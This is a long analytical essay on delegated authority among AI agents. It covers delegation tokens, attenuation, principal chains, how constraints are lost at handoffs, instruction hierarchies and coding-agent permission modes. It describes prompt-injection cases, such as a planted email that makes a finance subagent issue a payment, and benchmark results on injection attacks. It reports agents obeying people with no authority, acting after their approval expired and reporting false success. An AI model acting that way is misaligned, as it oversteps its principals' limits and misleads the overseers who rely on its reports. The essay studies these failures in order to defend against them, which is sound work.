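  "sub": "engineer@company.example",
  "aud": "billing-database",
  "scope": "records.read records.correct",
  "act": {
    "sub": "database-subagent",
    "act": { "sub": "coding-agent" }
  }
}
```

The first line names the subject, the engineer whose authority the token carries. The "aud" (audience) field identifies the system that should accept the token, and "scope" lists the permitted actions. The "act" field names the actor now using the token, the database subagent. The coding agent is nested one level deeper because it was the previous actor. An impersonation token would have no "act" field.

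To get this token, the subagent sends an authorisation server two tokens, one representing the engineer and one representing itself. If it sends only the engineer's, the server cannot issue a delegation token. The engineer's token may also contain a "may_act" field naming who may act for the engineer, so the server can refuse other programs.

The standard preserves the history of a job, but earlier actors are "informational only", and a system deciding whether to allow a request must consider only the token's main fields and the current actor. An investigator could trace the correction back to the coding agent afterwards, but the database could not use that agent's involvement as a reason to refuse it. The standard also does not require the scope to shrink at each exchange, and cancelling the first token does not automatically cancel the second.

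According to *Back to the Future*, a blog post from the US National Institute of Standards and Technology (NIST), it has quickly become common for people to give agents their own credentials. This is the fastest way to get an agent working, but the company can no longer prove whether the person or the agent acted, and the agent gains every permission the person has.

### The confused deputy

Some agents have wider permissions than the person they are serving. The programmer Norm Hardy described the danger in 1988 with a story about a compiler, a program that turns source code into runnable software. The compiler had permission to write to a system folder because it kept usage statistics there. Users could tell it where to put some of its output, and one user gave the name of the company's billing file, which was in the same folder. The compiler overwrote the file, even though the user had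 no permission to change it. Hardy called such a program a confused deputy, meaning one that uses its own permissions for somebody who lacks them.

Surapani and colleagues describe the same failure in a team of agents. A user asks an assistant to summarise the invoices in an inbox. One message contains text requesting a payment. The assistant passes the request to a finance subagent without mentioning that the user asked only for a summary. The subagent has a valid credential for payments, so the payment system accepts the order. The email's sender has therefore spent the company's money without any right to do so. Unlike Hardy's compiler, which received the harmful file name as an explicit instruction from a user, the assistant found the request in material it had been told to read.

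Attenuation would have stopped the payment, provided the finance subagent acted under the scope it received for this job and not under a standing credential of its own. Under this rule, a party may pass on part of its scope but never more than it has, so an assistant with permission only to read invoices could not have given the subagent permission to pay them. Recording both the user and the subagent in the token would not have stopped the payment if the token's scope included payments. Similarly, the compiler would have failed to overwrite the billing file if it had written the user's output with the user's permissions.

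One way to enforce attenuation is a macaroon, a token to which any holder can add restrictions that later holders cannot remove. To add a restriction, the holder computes a new signature from the old signature and the restriction, then passes on the token with only the new signature. Removing the restriction would require the old signature, which is impractical to compute from the new one. The coding agent could therefore add "billing database only" and "until 6 pm" before giving the token to its subagent, without contacting a server. The database must be able to interpret and check both restrictions.

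Attenuation protects less when the dangerous action is part of the job. The billing repair includes refunds, so a refund to a stranger, requested through a planted message, could fall within the subagent's scope.

### A chain that can only narrow

An agent that has fallen for a planted message is a poor judge of how much authority to pass on. Muruaga (2026), in *Bounded Agents*, therefore has software outside the model calculate the scope at every step. It records a principal chain, the ordered list of parties from the human to the agent now acting. Each party gets the overlap between the previous party's scope and the scope of its own role:

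S(pᵢ) = S(pᵢ₋₁) ⊓ S_role(pᵢ)

A scope has four parts: the permitted resources R, action types A and classes of data D, and the forbidden combinations of actions X. The overlap of two scopes is:

S₁ ⊓ S₂ = (R₁ ∩ R₂, A₁ ∩ A₂, D₁ ∩ D₂, X₁ ∪ X₂)

Permissions survive only if both scopes include them, while a prohibition survives if either does. In the billing case, with the classes of data left out, the calculation could go like this:

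| Party | What its role allows | What it receives |
|---|---|---|
| Engineer | Code, billing database, payment service; read, edit, delete, refund, email | The same |
| Coding agent | Code, billing database, payment service, test server; read, edit, refund, email; no reading and emailing in one session | Code, billing database, payment service; read, edit, refund, email; the same ban |
| Database subagent | Billing database, payroll database, payment service; read, edit, delete, refund | Billing database, payment service; read, edit, refund; the same ban |

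The coding agent loses access to the test server because the engineer has no access to it. The subagent's general-purpose role includes the payroll database, but the subagent cannot use it because neither the engineer nor the coding agent can pass on that access. The subagent also loses the right to delete, even though its role and the engineer's permissions both include it, because the coding agent between them does not have that right to pass on.

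The ban on combining actions covers the whole session. If the subagent reads customer records and the coding agent then tries to send an email, the software refuses the email, even though each agent had permission for its own action. The software could not detect this combination from two separate tokens.

Each chain also has a delegation budget with six ceilings, which limit the length of the chain, the total potential damage, the number of irreversible actions, the sensitivity of the data, the mixing of separate domains and the computing cost. A ceiling can fall from one party to the next but never rise, and whatever the chain has already used counts against each party's ceiling. Suppose the engineer allows 200 refunds and the coding agent's role allows 120. The subagent's role would allow 150, but its ceiling stays at 120. If the coding agent has already issued 15 refunds, the subagent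 has 105 left.

For potential damage, the company scores each resource from 0 to 1. A party can reach only those resources in its scope whose score fits within the remaining allowance:

reachable resources = R ∩ {r : damage(r) ≤ ceiling − amount used}

If the ceiling is 1.0 and the chain has used 0.5, the subagent can reach a billing database scored at 0.3 but not a payment service scored at 0.6, even if it has refunds left. Muruaga proves that the set of reachable resources never grows along the chain, because the resources in scope cannot increase, the ceiling cannot rise and the amount used cannot fall.

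The proof covers a single line of delegation, not two subagents working side by side. *Rethinking Access Control for AI Agents* (Zhou and Zhang, 2026) describes an agent with permission to buy one item that gives the job to two purchasing agents. Each stays within its limit of one, but together they buy two. To prevent this, the agents share a count, and each reserves its purchase on it before buying, with the check and the reservation as one indivisible step. Retries are harder to control. After a timeout, an ordinary program repeats the same request with the same identifier, but an AI agent may make a new plan, split the purchase in two or switch to another tool, so the service may not recognise the repeat.

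### What the tests of "Bounded Agents" measured

Muruaga tested the system on public benchmarks for planted-instruction attacks. On InjecAgent, Muruaga assumed that the agent had already obeyed the attacker and checked whether the software blocked the resulting action. Every attack therefore succeeds without protection. On AgentDojo, Muruaga inserted the attacker's command after the agent's first legitimate step.

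| Attack | Success without the system | Success with it |
|---|---|---|
| Stealing data, InjecAgent (544 cases) | 100% | 0% |
| Direct harm, InjecAgent (510 cases) | 100% | 60.4% |
| Sending out data or money, AgentDojo | 75–100%, depending on the domain | 0% |
| Destroying data, AgentDojo | 38.6% | 4.0% |
| Manipulating records, AgentDojo | 90.5% | 12.1% |

Stealing data takes two actions, reading it and sending it out, so banning the combination stops it. Most of the direct-harm attacks succeeded because they needed only one action, which the agent had permission to take. The zero success rate for data theft also depends on a complete list of bans. When Muruaga removed one pair of actions from the list, 39.9% of the data thefts succeeded.

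The software also reduced the share of legitimate user tasks completed across 949 AgentDojo tests with a live model. The share fell by 13.9 percentage points when the software refused every action that needed approval, and by 8.6 points when a simulated human approved those actions. In the banking domain, refusing them all cut completion from 68.8% to 50.0%.

These results support banning combinations and checking actions against the declared task more than they support the principal chain, because those two checks did most of the blocking in the benchmarks. Progent, a rival system that checks each tool call against written rules, also stopped every attack in a matched comparison and completed slightly more tasks. Muruaga tested the chain itself in 99 scenarios with two to eight steps, and all came out as intended. This shows that the software follows its design, but Muruaga wrote the scenarios,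 so they provide little evidence of how it would handle attacks that the design did not anticipate.

### Full, scoped and conditional delegation

Every party in Muruaga's chain receives a limited scope. Ibrahim and Li (2026), in *Overlaying Governance*, set out a wider range of choices, of which three matter most for the billing repair:

| Delegation | What the subagent may do | Main weakness |
|---|---|---|
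| Full | Anything the engineer may do | A planted instruction can draw on all of it |
| Scoped | Read and correct billing records | Permission continues when circumstances change |
| Conditional | Act only while the billing run is paused | The system needs a trustworthy report that the run is paused |

The engineer can combine a scope with a condition, and usually should. Ibrahim and Li also describe time limits, limits on how many times agents may pass a job on, and delegation that takes effect only when several people agree. They compare full delegation to impersonation, although they want every agent to have its own identity. So a system can correctly record who authorised an action and which agent took it, yet still give the agent far too much authority. Recording the agent's name helps people trace the action, but only a narrower scope limits the damage the agent can do.

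Ibrahim and Li object to relying on tokens because a token's contents stay fixed after the server issues it. Their system keeps a live map of who has delegated to whom and checks it at every request. An agent may open a file only if a chain of delegation leads back to a user who may open it and the agent has an active session in the part of the organisation that the file belongs to. If the engineer delegates for an hour, the first check after the hour fails, even if the agent still holds a token. Ibrahim and Li support the design with proofs and with speed tests on synthetic data. The design assumes a central service that all parties trust, which is realistic within one company but much less so when the agent works with a bank.

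Even with a live map, the company cannot undo everything. Zhou and Zhang point out that withdrawing permission stops future requests but does not cancel one a service has already accepted, or recall data a recipient already has. If the engineer withdraws permission just after the subagent submits a refund, the company should count that refund against the limit until the bank reports the outcome.

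The two recent reviews would both add other controls to the record. Surapani and colleagues match the control to the risk. An agent could use a narrow token for low-risk reading, the server would check both agent and user for medium-risk work, and a person would approve payments and deletions. Zhou and Zhang treat identity and delegation as one of four kinds of control, alongside writing the policy, checking actions and tracking data after an agent has read it. Tracking matters because a subagent allowed to read customer records might copy them into a summary, and a delegation record would not show where the copy went.

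### In the model's context or in the software around it

The simplest place for the record is the model's context, the text it receives as input. A developer can write there that the engineer authorised corrections to billing records and nothing else. The model can then take those limits into account when it chooses a plan. Zhou and Zhang give the example of an agent that can prepare a report on the company's own machines or send the data to an outside analysis service. Both plans may produce a good report, but only the first keeps the data within the company. An agent without the record might pick the second plan and get no information about the limit until the software blocks it.

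But nothing enforces text in the context. Models sometimes ignore it, and the sender of an email in the same context can claim to change it. Documents, like a subagent's report, should therefore count as information and not as commands. In Zhou and Zhang's example, a trusted directory can establish that the contact person the user approved is Alice, but a request in a document to copy in Bob cannot add him.

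Muruaga puts the binding record in a gateway, a program that every tool call must pass through, and treats everything the model writes as a request. Surapani and colleagues see a trade-off in where to place such a check. A check close to the model has the most information about the task, but an agent may find a way around it. A check at the database is hard to avoid, but the database may receive only a credential and no information about the task. They recommend several checks in layers.

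It seems best for both the software and the model to have a copy of the record, provided the copies serve different purposes. The software's copy determines what happens, and the model's copy helps the agent plan. If they differ, the software's copy should prevail, and any refusal should include the current limits so that the agent doesn't keep trying variations of the refused action.

The software can also help reveal tampering with the log. In Muruaga's design, each log entry includes a fingerprint calculated from the entry before it, so altering or removing an entry in the middle breaks the sequence. Deleting the newest entries doesn't break it, so the company should regularly store the latest fingerprint elsewhere. The gateway does not act when the log is unavailable, which guarantees a record of every action but means that a failed log would also stop the refunds.

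### Standards at NIST and the IETF

Companies that want two entries can start with the token-exchange standard from the Internet Engineering Task Force (IETF), which sets many of the internet's technical rules. The standard does not settle how to use the two entries for agents. McGuinness (2026), in *OAuth Actor Profile for Delegation*, notes that existing specifications have no consistent way to represent the actor across different types of token. A chain of delegation could therefore lose its meaning as it passes between companies. McGuinness proposed a common format in April, but it is an individual's draft that expires on 1 November 2026, not an IETF standard. Surapani and colleagues discuss another draft, which treats agents as running programs with delegated authority and calls for the user's context to be preserved along the chain.

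NIST is at an earlier stage. In February, Booth, Fisher and colleagues (2026) asked the public in *Accelerating the Adoption of Software and AI Agent Identity and Authorization* how to handle delegation "on behalf of" someone, how to tie an agent's identity to a human's, and how to keep logs that nobody can alter unnoticed. They proposed starting with agents inside organisations and leaving agents from untrusted outside sources for later. Galluzzo (2026) reports in *Advancing Standards for Agent Identity* that the paper drew more than 600 formal responses. By mid-November, NIST's cybersecurity centre had published a summary of the comments and was still taking feedback. Its project page, NCCoE's *Software and SI Agent Identity and Authorization* ("SI", for "super intelligence", replaces the paper's "AI"), still lists a draft project description as a future step, and NIST's planned practical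 guide is further off.

NIST's blog post nevertheless advises companies not to wait, because short-lived, narrowly scoped tokens for a single system are available today. It also points to two newer specifications. Rich Authorization Requests allow more detailed permissions than a list of scopes, and Transaction Tokens are meant to carry the details of an authorisation along a chain of people and agents so that the authorisation narrows at each step.

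### The case against explicit records

Checking a record takes little time. Muruaga's software needed at most 0.24 milliseconds for 99% of its checks on an idle laptop, not counting network delays. Setup takes longer, since each benchmark domain needed between three and nine forbidden pairs, and some needed up to eight longer sequences. Every system along the chain must also be able to read the record, but an old database may accept only a password. Surapani and colleagues warn that heavy procedures can drive staff to run agents without registering them, which leaves the company with no record. Detailed records can also reveal the names of employees and internal systems to outside firms. A second entry is probably worth the trouble for an agent that issues refunds, but hardly for one that only reads public documents.

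A more serious objection is that scopes are too coarse to express what a person wants. The engineer asks for refunds to customers whom the company charged twice, but the token contains only the word "refund". Zhou and Zhang describe a user who permits an agent to send one summary to Alice. The system records this correctly but issues a credential that allows sending mail, so the mail service would accept a message to Bob. Also, when a standard token covers several systems, every listed permission applies at every listed system. A token meant for reading the database and paying through the bank would therefore request payment rights at the database too.

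The same coarseness appears in Muruaga's results. In 14 of the 18 attacks that succeeded in the AgentDojo test, the attacker's action was the same type as the user's own task, such as creating a calendar event. Finer categories would help but take more work to write. The ban on reading and emailing in one session would stop the coding agent from emailing anyone after reading a single line of code, unless the company treats reading customer records as a separate type of action.

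More detailed permissions cannot solve the problem at the outset, because finding out which customers paid twice is part of the job. Zhou and Zhang suggest granting authority in stages. The subagent could first receive permission only to read the records and list the duplicate charges. The engineer would then approve a second token limited to the refunds on that list. This makes the scope match the intention much more closely, but it adds a pause and a list that somebody has to read.

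Even a complete record can give false assurance. Suppose the subagent mistakes two genuine purchases of the same product for a double charge and puts the customer on the list. The engineer approves it, the token lists the right parties, the refund stays under the ceiling and the log is intact. An auditor who checks only the record would find nothing wrong. Someone would have to compare the refund with what the customer bought to discover the mistake.

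## How authority is lost when agents pass work on

A delegation record can limit what a subagent may do, but the subagent learns what the engineer wants from a message that another agent wrote. If that message drops or distorts one of the engineer's limits, the subagent can break the limit even when every token is valid and every log entry is correct. *Intelligent AI Delegation*, which three Google DeepMind researchers published in February 2026, treats delegation as a transfer of authority and responsibility as well as work. It uses two ideas from research on human organisations to explain how the transfer goes wrong.

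### Silence and indifference

An authority gradient, a term from aviation, is a gap in rank, ability or experience between people who work together. When the gap is large, the senior person may leave something out of the instructions, assuming the junior one already knows it. The junior person may notice a problem and say nothing, as some first officers do when the captain is flying. The DeepMind researchers expect the same problems among AI agents. An orchestrator may overestimate a subagent and give it too hard a job, and the subagent may go along with a bad request because models tend to follow instructions and agree with whoever gives them.

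A zone of indifference is the range of orders that a subordinate carries out without examining them. In current AI systems, safety training and standing instructions set the limits of this zone, and the model complies with any request that doesn't break a firm rule. Most mistakes in delegation involve orders well within those limits. For example, running a correction on the billing database is routine work for a database subagent, so it has no reason to stop, even if the engineer ruled out that step two messages earlier. In a long chain of agents, each may check only that its own instruction looks acceptable and then pass the mistake on.

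The framework argues from human organisations and reports no experiments of its own. Other researchers have since measured several of the failures it describes.

### Four ways to lose one constraint

Suppose the engineer wants the billing repair developed on a copy of the database first. They tell the coding agent, "Do not touch production data", meaning the live records of real customers. The coding agent passes the job to the database subagent, which passes the testing to a third agent. The constraint can disappear at either handoff:

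| How the constraint is lost | What the next agent might read |
|---|---|
| Omission | "Write a script that corrects the duplicate charges, and run it." |
| Weakening | "Be careful with production data." |
| A later instruction | "Do not touch production data", then, an hour later, "Run it on everything before noon." |
| Presumed waiver | "The production restriction was for the first test, which passed." |

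*AppSci-Bench* (2026), a benchmark in which AI models build other agents, measured how often required details were omitted at a single handoff. An orchestrator read the specification and sent written instructions to a coding subagent, which started each call with a new conversation and saw only those instructions. In 29 of 292 builds (9.9%), the orchestrator had a required field name but never passed it on. Claude Opus 4.8 and GPT-5.5 each made this omission in 4 of 18 builds, and weaker models made it more often. The true rate is higher, because the researchers did not count details that the orchestrator sent only after the subagent had written the code.

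Most of these losses came in compliance review tasks, where the builds with a loss scored 0.18 on average and the others 0.44. Weaker models lost the name more often, so some of that gap may reflect their poorer work in general.

Weakening is harder to spot because the words are still there. *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"* (2026) tested agents on tasks with a blocker, a condition that forbids the next step. When the next agent received the blockers as explicit records, it kept them all and took no forbidden action. The researchers then tried five kinds of rewriting, all of which weakened the blockers even though the permissions never changed. Summaries left out whether a blocker was still in force, who could lift it, or what to do instead. Other rewritings turned a missing authorisation into an optional check. "Ownership deferral", whose name suggests that the note leaves the blocker for its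 owner to deal with, stopped the blocker from working in 76.7% of cases and led to the forbidden action in 60.8%.

The third loss involves a rule in OpenAI's *Model Spec* (2025) that a later instruction replaces an earlier one from the same level of authority if the two conflict, since people change their minds. But "everything" in the engineer's second message might mean every record in the copy. The *Model Spec* also tells the model to assume that earlier context still applies where that is plausible and, if the instructions are unclear, to ask before taking a step with serious consequences. The coding agent can do this because it has both messages. The third agent may receive them merged into one paragraph, without knowing which words came from the engineer and which from an agent with no right to lift the ban.

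An agent can presume a waiver without receiving any new instruction. *Multi-Agent AI Safety as an Institutional Design Problem* (2026) describes an experiment on this problem. A planning agent holds a restricted document and can give it to a compliant specialist within its own organisation or to a more attractive one outside. The software stores the original restriction separately from the permission that agents see. In one condition, ordinary changes to the document's form can make the visible permission look open although the restriction still applies. In the billing case, a copy of customer records might lose its "production" label when an agent exports it to a spreadsheet, and the next agent would see an unrestricted file.

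### Five steps at 95 per cent

Small losses add up along a chain. If each step keeps the constraint with probability p, and the steps are independent, the chance that it survives n steps is pⁿ:

| Kept at each step | Kept after five steps | Kept after ten steps |
|---|---|---|
| 99% | 95% | 90% |
| 95% | 77% | 60% |
| 90% | 59% | 35% |

Real steps are not independent, so an estimate that assumes they are can be too high or too low. The wording stays much the same from step to step, so a clear constraint tends to survive the whole chain and a vague one tends to fail early. Suppose nine constraints in ten are clear, with a 99% chance of surviving each step, and the tenth is vague, with a 59% chance. The average for a first step is still 95%, but 86% of the constraints survive all five steps, because the losses fall mostly on the vague ones. A company that tested only clear constraints would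 miss those losses.

Accumulated damage, by contrast, makes later loss more likely. An agent that reads "be careful with production data" instead of a flat ban has less to preserve, so it is more likely to drop the constraint altogether. If the chance of keeping a constraint falls by five points a step, from 95% at the first to 75% at the fifth, only 44% of constraints survive all five steps. Agents built on the same model may also share a blind spot, so having another copy read the instructions adds less protection than a second reader normally would.

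The formula also assumes that a lost constraint is never recovered, but if every agent can read the engineer's original message, a bad summary at the second step need not affect the fifth. When one agent in AppSci-Bench both read the specification and wrote the code, there was no handoff in which the field name could be lost. But handoffs also have a benefit, because a subagent that starts afresh avoids the clutter that builds up during a long task. *Signed but Not Safe* (2026) cites work by Anchan and Sen on when that benefit outweighs what is lost in the handoff.

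### How much failure comes from handoffs

In 2025, Cemri and colleagues published the best-known attempt to sort the failures of multi-agent systems by cause. *The Six Sigma Agent* (2026) reports that they labelled more than 1,600 records of agents at work in seven software frameworks and found 14 kinds of failure. *From LLM Reasoning to Autonomous AI Agents* (2025) describes an earlier version, in which human experts labelled 150 tasks across five frameworks. The failures fell into three groups: faults in design and specification, misalignment between agents, and poor checking or stopping. The researchers also tried defining each agent's role more clearly and changing how the orchestrator ran the work, but neither was enough to solve the problem.

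These groups don't show exactly what share of failures comes from unclear roles or lost information, because a failure can have several causes. If a subagent changes live records, a reviewer could blame the vague specification, the orchestrator's silence or the missing final check, and all three might have contributed. *Understanding Communication Failures in Multi-Agent LLM Systems* (2026) therefore allows several labels for each failure. It also studied only discussions that ended in a wrong answer, so it cannot show how often the same lapses occur in discussions that reach the right one.

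AppSci-Bench comes closer to a usable share because it traced one detail, a field name. For each failure, the researchers checked whether the orchestrator had obtained the name and passed it on, and whether the subagent had used it. Lost information in this narrow sense affected about one build in ten. That rate covers one kind of detail at one handoff, and it may be different for a prohibition. Code with the wrong field name tends to fail a test, but a script that ignores the ban on production data may run without errors.

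### When two instructions conflict

If the constraint reaches the last agent intact but alongside an instruction that contradicts it, the agent has to know which one ranks higher. Researchers call this ranking an instruction hierarchy. The usual test pairs a system message, which holds the developer's standing instructions, with a user message that conflicts with it. *Language Shapes Instruction Hierarchy Compliance in Multilingual LLMs* (2026) adds tool output as a third, lowest level. It runs each task with and without the conflicting instruction, so that a model's failure to do the task at all does not count as disobedience.

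*How Language Models Choose Sides* (2026) tested eight models on conflicts between system and user instructions. Some tended to follow the system message, others the user, and the channel an instruction came through made no difference to the rest. Among Google's Gemma 4 models, the larger ones gave more weight to the system message.

The researchers also studied the internal activity of Llama-3.1-8B, a small model that usually followed the user when the user's instruction conflicted with the system message. They could predict from this activity which instruction the model would follow, and by altering it they raised compliance with the system message from 13.2% to 53.0%. This part of the study covered only four conflicts. All the conflicts concerned matters that a program can check, such as formatting and word choice. A model that ignores a rule about bullet points might still respect a ban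 on changing customer records, or the reverse.

Tests that involve real actions are harder to build. *IH-Benchmark* (2026) points out that IHEval, an earlier and broader test, included tool use but supplied the tool calls ready-made. The model never chose actions that would change the system it was working in, whereas the database subagent does.

Developers can train models on such conflicts. In *Reasoning Up the Instruction Ladder for Controllable Language Models* (2025), one model rewrote half of the users' requests to conflict with the system message. The model being trained earned rewards for working out which part of a request to refuse while still helping with the rest. The method covers two levels of authority, the system message and the user, which is fewer than in a chain with an engineer, an orchestrator and two subagents.

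Training also needs a reliable judge. *IF-RewardBench* (2026) tested models that grade other models' answers, and found that they often preferred an answer that obeyed the user but violated the system message. On examples from IHEval, most of these judges did significantly worse than random guessing. A developer who relied on such a judge could reward the wrong behaviour, and a company that used one to review its subagents might approve the run that the engineer had ruled out.

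### Obeying people with no authority

An instruction may also come from someone with no place in the hierarchy. *Exploring the Hidden Cost of the World Around AI Agents* (2026) had agents come across an instruction from a person who had not set the task. The agents had orders to work alone and never ask for confirmation. The researchers therefore counted two responses as correct: finishing the user's task as written, or stopping and saying why. This is what some of the models did in the runs where they read the message:

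| Model | Acted on the message | Finished the task as written | Stopped and said so |
|---|---|---|---|
| GPT-6 Astra | 29.4% | 65.0% | 1.7% |
| GPT-5.6 Terra | 52.1% | 37.7% | 5.8% |
| Claude Fable 5.1 | 56.2% | 42.1% | 0.0% |
| Claude Opus 5 | 63.9% | 31.8% | 0.3% |
| GPT-5.6 Sol | 68.5% | 28.5% | 0.4% |
| Gemini 3.8 Flash | 72.7% | 22.4% | 1.0% |

In the remaining runs, the agents failed in some other way. Agents that acted on the message almost always reported success, so a user who read only the final report would have had no warning. The ban on asking questions makes the test harsher than many real jobs, where asking the user would often be the best response. But subagents often work under the same ban, since the person who could answer is talking to the orchestrator.

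In *Agents of Chaos* (2026), testers asked agents that belonged to someone else to run commands, transfer data and fetch private emails. Some testers had no connection with the laboratory, and the owner had never mentioned them to the agents. One tester told an agent that time was running out. The agents complied with most requests and disclosed 124 email records. They refused only requests that looked openly suspicious, such as handing over their own configuration files. These case studies don't establish a general rate, but they fit the idea of a zone of indifference well, because the agents judged how harmful a request looked and paid much less attention to who was making it.

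### "The user agreed"

A false or mistaken claim is harder for a subagent to resist when it comes from its orchestrator than from a stranger, because the orchestrator has some authority over it. Suppose the third agent still has the ban on production data, and the database subagent tells it, "The user agreed to the production run." The third agent would read the same sentence whether the engineer agreed to exactly that, wrote "looks good" under a test plan and the coding agent took it as consent to the whole repair, or was never asked.

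Anthropic's constitution for Claude states that when an AI agent relays an approval it lacks the authority to give, Claude should treat the message as one of the "reports that approvals were given, rather than direct approvals themselves". Authority to approve cannot grow as it passes down the chain, and Claude should check consequential approvals against other information, especially when the action is harmful or irreversible. So although a subagent should normally give weight to its orchestrator's instructions, the orchestrator cannot lift a ban that the engineer imposed.

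OpenAI's Model Spec of October 2025 leads to a similar answer through its rules on scope. An agent must keep to the agreed scope unless that scope is "explicitly updated and approved by the original user or developer". Subagents must work under the same scope and respect later changes, including an order to stop. Text from tools and from the model itself has no authority unless a higher-level instruction grants it some.

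That last rule is difficult to apply in practice because the model relies on the surrounding application to label each message as coming from a user, a developer or a tool. If a coding tool passes the orchestrator's message to the subagent labeled as a user message, "the user agreed" looks like the user's own words. The subagent could then obey the wrong party without breaking any rule it can see. Surapani and colleagues propose that the system separately track who passed authority to whom and where each piece of text came from, and check both before an action.

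*AI Agents and the Law* (2025) explains that, under the law, a human agent's actual authority likewise depends on what the principal has indicated, and extends to what the agent reasonably understands the task to need. If the engineer asks for a repair, for example, the agent can read the error log without being told to. This implied authority covers what the instructions leave out, so it would be a poor excuse for ignoring an explicit ban. A human agent who exceeds their authority can be liable for doing so.

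Even a genuine approval can expire before the agent uses it. *Temporary Authority, Permanent Effects* (2026) gave agents 18 tasks that ended in a lasting change to a service. Their instructions allowed the change only while the approval and its conditions still held. In some runs, the authority changed partway through. The agent received no message about it, received a notice, or had a tool with which it could look up the current status. The table counts how many of 36 such runs ended in an unauthorised change:

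| Model family | No message | Notice | Status tool |
|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen | 26 | 15 | 26 |
| Gemma | 34 | 10 | 32 |
| GPT | 25 | 1 | 2 |

The high numbers without a message are unsurprising. With the status tool, the result depended on whether the model used it. After the change, the GPT model made 34 status queries, Gemma made 6 and Qwen made none. The GPT model also completed all 72 runs in which the approval stayed valid, so it was not generally reluctant to act. A notice helped every model, but Qwen still went ahead in 15 of 36 runs. If the system checked the approval at every request, as Ibrahim and Li's does with delegations, the result would not depend on whether the model decided to check.

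### Which remedies have evidence behind them

The DeepMind framework proposes several defences. *AESP* (2026), a design for payments by AI agents, describes the framework as conceptual and notes that its authors left implementation open. Some of the parts have had tests elsewhere:

| Remedy | How it would work | Evidence |
|---|---|---|
| Cognitive friction | An agent stops at a permitted but ambiguous request and challenges it or asks a person | Proposal |
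| Contract-first decomposition | An agent delegates only work whose result somebody can verify, and splits the rest further | Proposal |
| Attenuation | A subagent receives only the permissions its part requires | Muruaga's tests, on scenarios he wrote |
| Attestation | Each agent checks its subagent's work and signs a report on it | Working signature schemes, which do not test whether the report is right |
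| Liability firebreak | At set points, an agent accepts liability for everything further down or stops and asks the human for new authority | Proposal |

Friction addresses the zone of indifference most directly, but the framework itself includes a warning that people who receive too many verification requests will start to approve them by habit. It would reserve interruptions for uncertain or critical work. An agent must then recognise when a request is uncertain, and a subagent that never received the ban on production data has no reason to doubt a request to use it.

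Contract-first decomposition suits this constraint better than most because the company can verify "Do not touch production data" by searching the production log for changes made during the job. An instruction like "Fix the billing fault properly" is harder to verify. A firebreak would also help if it made the third agent stop before its first write to a live system. The other option, in which the agent accepts liability, means little unless a company with money would cover that liability.

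Signatures can prove which agent sent a message and that nobody altered it on the way. But *Signed but Not Safe* notes that one existing scheme signs details of tools, scope and routing, but not what the user required. A subagent could therefore receive a correctly signed instruction even though the orchestrator had dropped the ban from it.

*SentinelAgent* (2026) goes further by checking intent. Its software compares a planned action with the purpose of the delegation, enforces scope while the agent acts, and inspects the output afterwards. On 516 scenarios in ten categories of attack, the three checks together caught every attack without a false alarm. As in Muruaga's tests of the principal chain, the researchers wrote the scenarios themselves. In a separate stress test, the scope rules held, but the intent check became less effective when attackers paraphrased skilfully. This weakness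 matters here because even ordinary paraphrase between cooperating agents can turn a ban into advice.

The best result so far came from the control condition of *When "Must" Becomes "Maybe"*, where each blocker was passed on as a record with four fixed fields and no agent violated it. The coding agent could do the same by copying the engineer's ban word for word into a field that no subagent may edit, and adding who can lift it and what to do if the job can't go on without production data. Someone still has to recognise which of the engineer's sentences belong in that field. If the engineer had written "I'd rather we worked on the copy for now", the coding agent might have taken it for a preference and left it in the text for the next agent to summarise.

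## Approving, stopping and answering for software agents' work

Even if the engineer's ban on touching production data reaches the last agent word for word, something still has to check that agent's commands before they run. Coding agents offer several ways to do this, and the user chooses one by setting a permission mode.

### Who decides in each mode

By default, Claude Code, Anthropic's coding agent, used to ask its user before every file change and command. Anthropic's *Auto mode for Claude Code* describes that default as deliberately conservative and concedes that it stops people from starting a large task and walking away. Users could write rules to allow certain commands, or they could confine the agent to a sandbox (an isolated part of the computer) or switch the checks off. In March 2026 Anthropic added auto mode, in which a second model judges the riskier actions. Anthropic's *Auto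 mode is now the default in Claude Code* (2026) announced that new sessions on individual and team plans would start in this mode from 14 August.

| Mode | Who decides whether an action goes ahead |
|---|---|
| Asking before each action | The user, one prompt at a time |
| Preset limits | The user, in advance, through rules or a sandbox |
| Auto mode | A second model, under rules that the user or company can edit |
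| Bypass | The agent |

The user has command authority in every row because they can interrupt the agent or change the mode. An administrator can overrule the user's choice of mode by fixing the default for the whole company or disabling auto mode. OpenAI's Codex offers comparable choices, including Auto-review and Full Access.

The second model in auto mode can refuse an action but cannot order one, which makes it something like a pilot monitoring. Anthropic's *How we built Claude Code auto mode* explains the procedure:

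1. The agent may read files and edit those in its project folder without a check, since the user can review and undo such edits.
2. Most other actions, such as running commands or starting a subagent, go to a fast filter that answers only yes or no and leans towards blocking.
3. If the filter objects, the model looks at the same action again and reasons about it before deciding.
4. If it still objects, the agent learns why and should look for a safer method, without trying to get round the block.
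5. After three blocks in a row, or 20 in a session, the software goes back to asking the user. If the agent is running unattended, the software ends the process.

The second model receives the user's messages and the agent's commands, but not the agent's explanations or the contents of files and web pages. The agent therefore can't persuade it to approve a command, and instructions planted in a web page can't reach it. However, the second model sometimes can't determine where a detail came from. If the agent issues a command to cancel job 123, the second model can't determine whether the agent found that number in a search result or made it up.

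### How often people approve, interrupt or let the agent run

Anthropic's *Measuring AI agent autonomy in practice* (2026) analysed millions of interactions from late 2025 and early 2026, when Claude Code still asked for approval by default. Users with fewer than 50 sessions let it run without any approvals in about 20% of sessions, rising to over 40% by 750 sessions. But experienced users also interrupted more often, in about 9% of turns, compared with 5% for people with around ten sessions. A turn runs from when the agent starts working until it finishes, asks something or is interrupted.

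Anthropic infers that people supervise differently as they gain experience, moving from checking each step beforehand to watching and stepping in when something goes wrong. This is plausible, but the interruption rate is weak evidence that experienced users watch closely. A turn without approval prompts probably contains more work to interrupt, and experienced users may bring harder tasks. Users most often interrupted to supply missing technical context or a correction (32% of interruptions). Another 17% of interruptions happened because the agent was slow, stuck or doing too much.

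Claude Code also stops itself to ask for clarification. On the most complex tasks, it did so more than twice as often as on the simplest, and more often than people interrupted it. In 35% of these stops it offered a choice between approaches, and in 11% it asked for approval or confirmation. The study cannot show whether it stopped at the right moments.

The median turn lasts about 45 seconds, but the longest 0.1% went from under 25 minutes in autumn 2025 to over 45 minutes by January. Among other companies' agents built on Claude, 73% of actions appeared to have a person involved in some way and 0.8% appeared irreversible. Claude made these classifications and tended to overstate human involvement, so the 73% is an upper limit.

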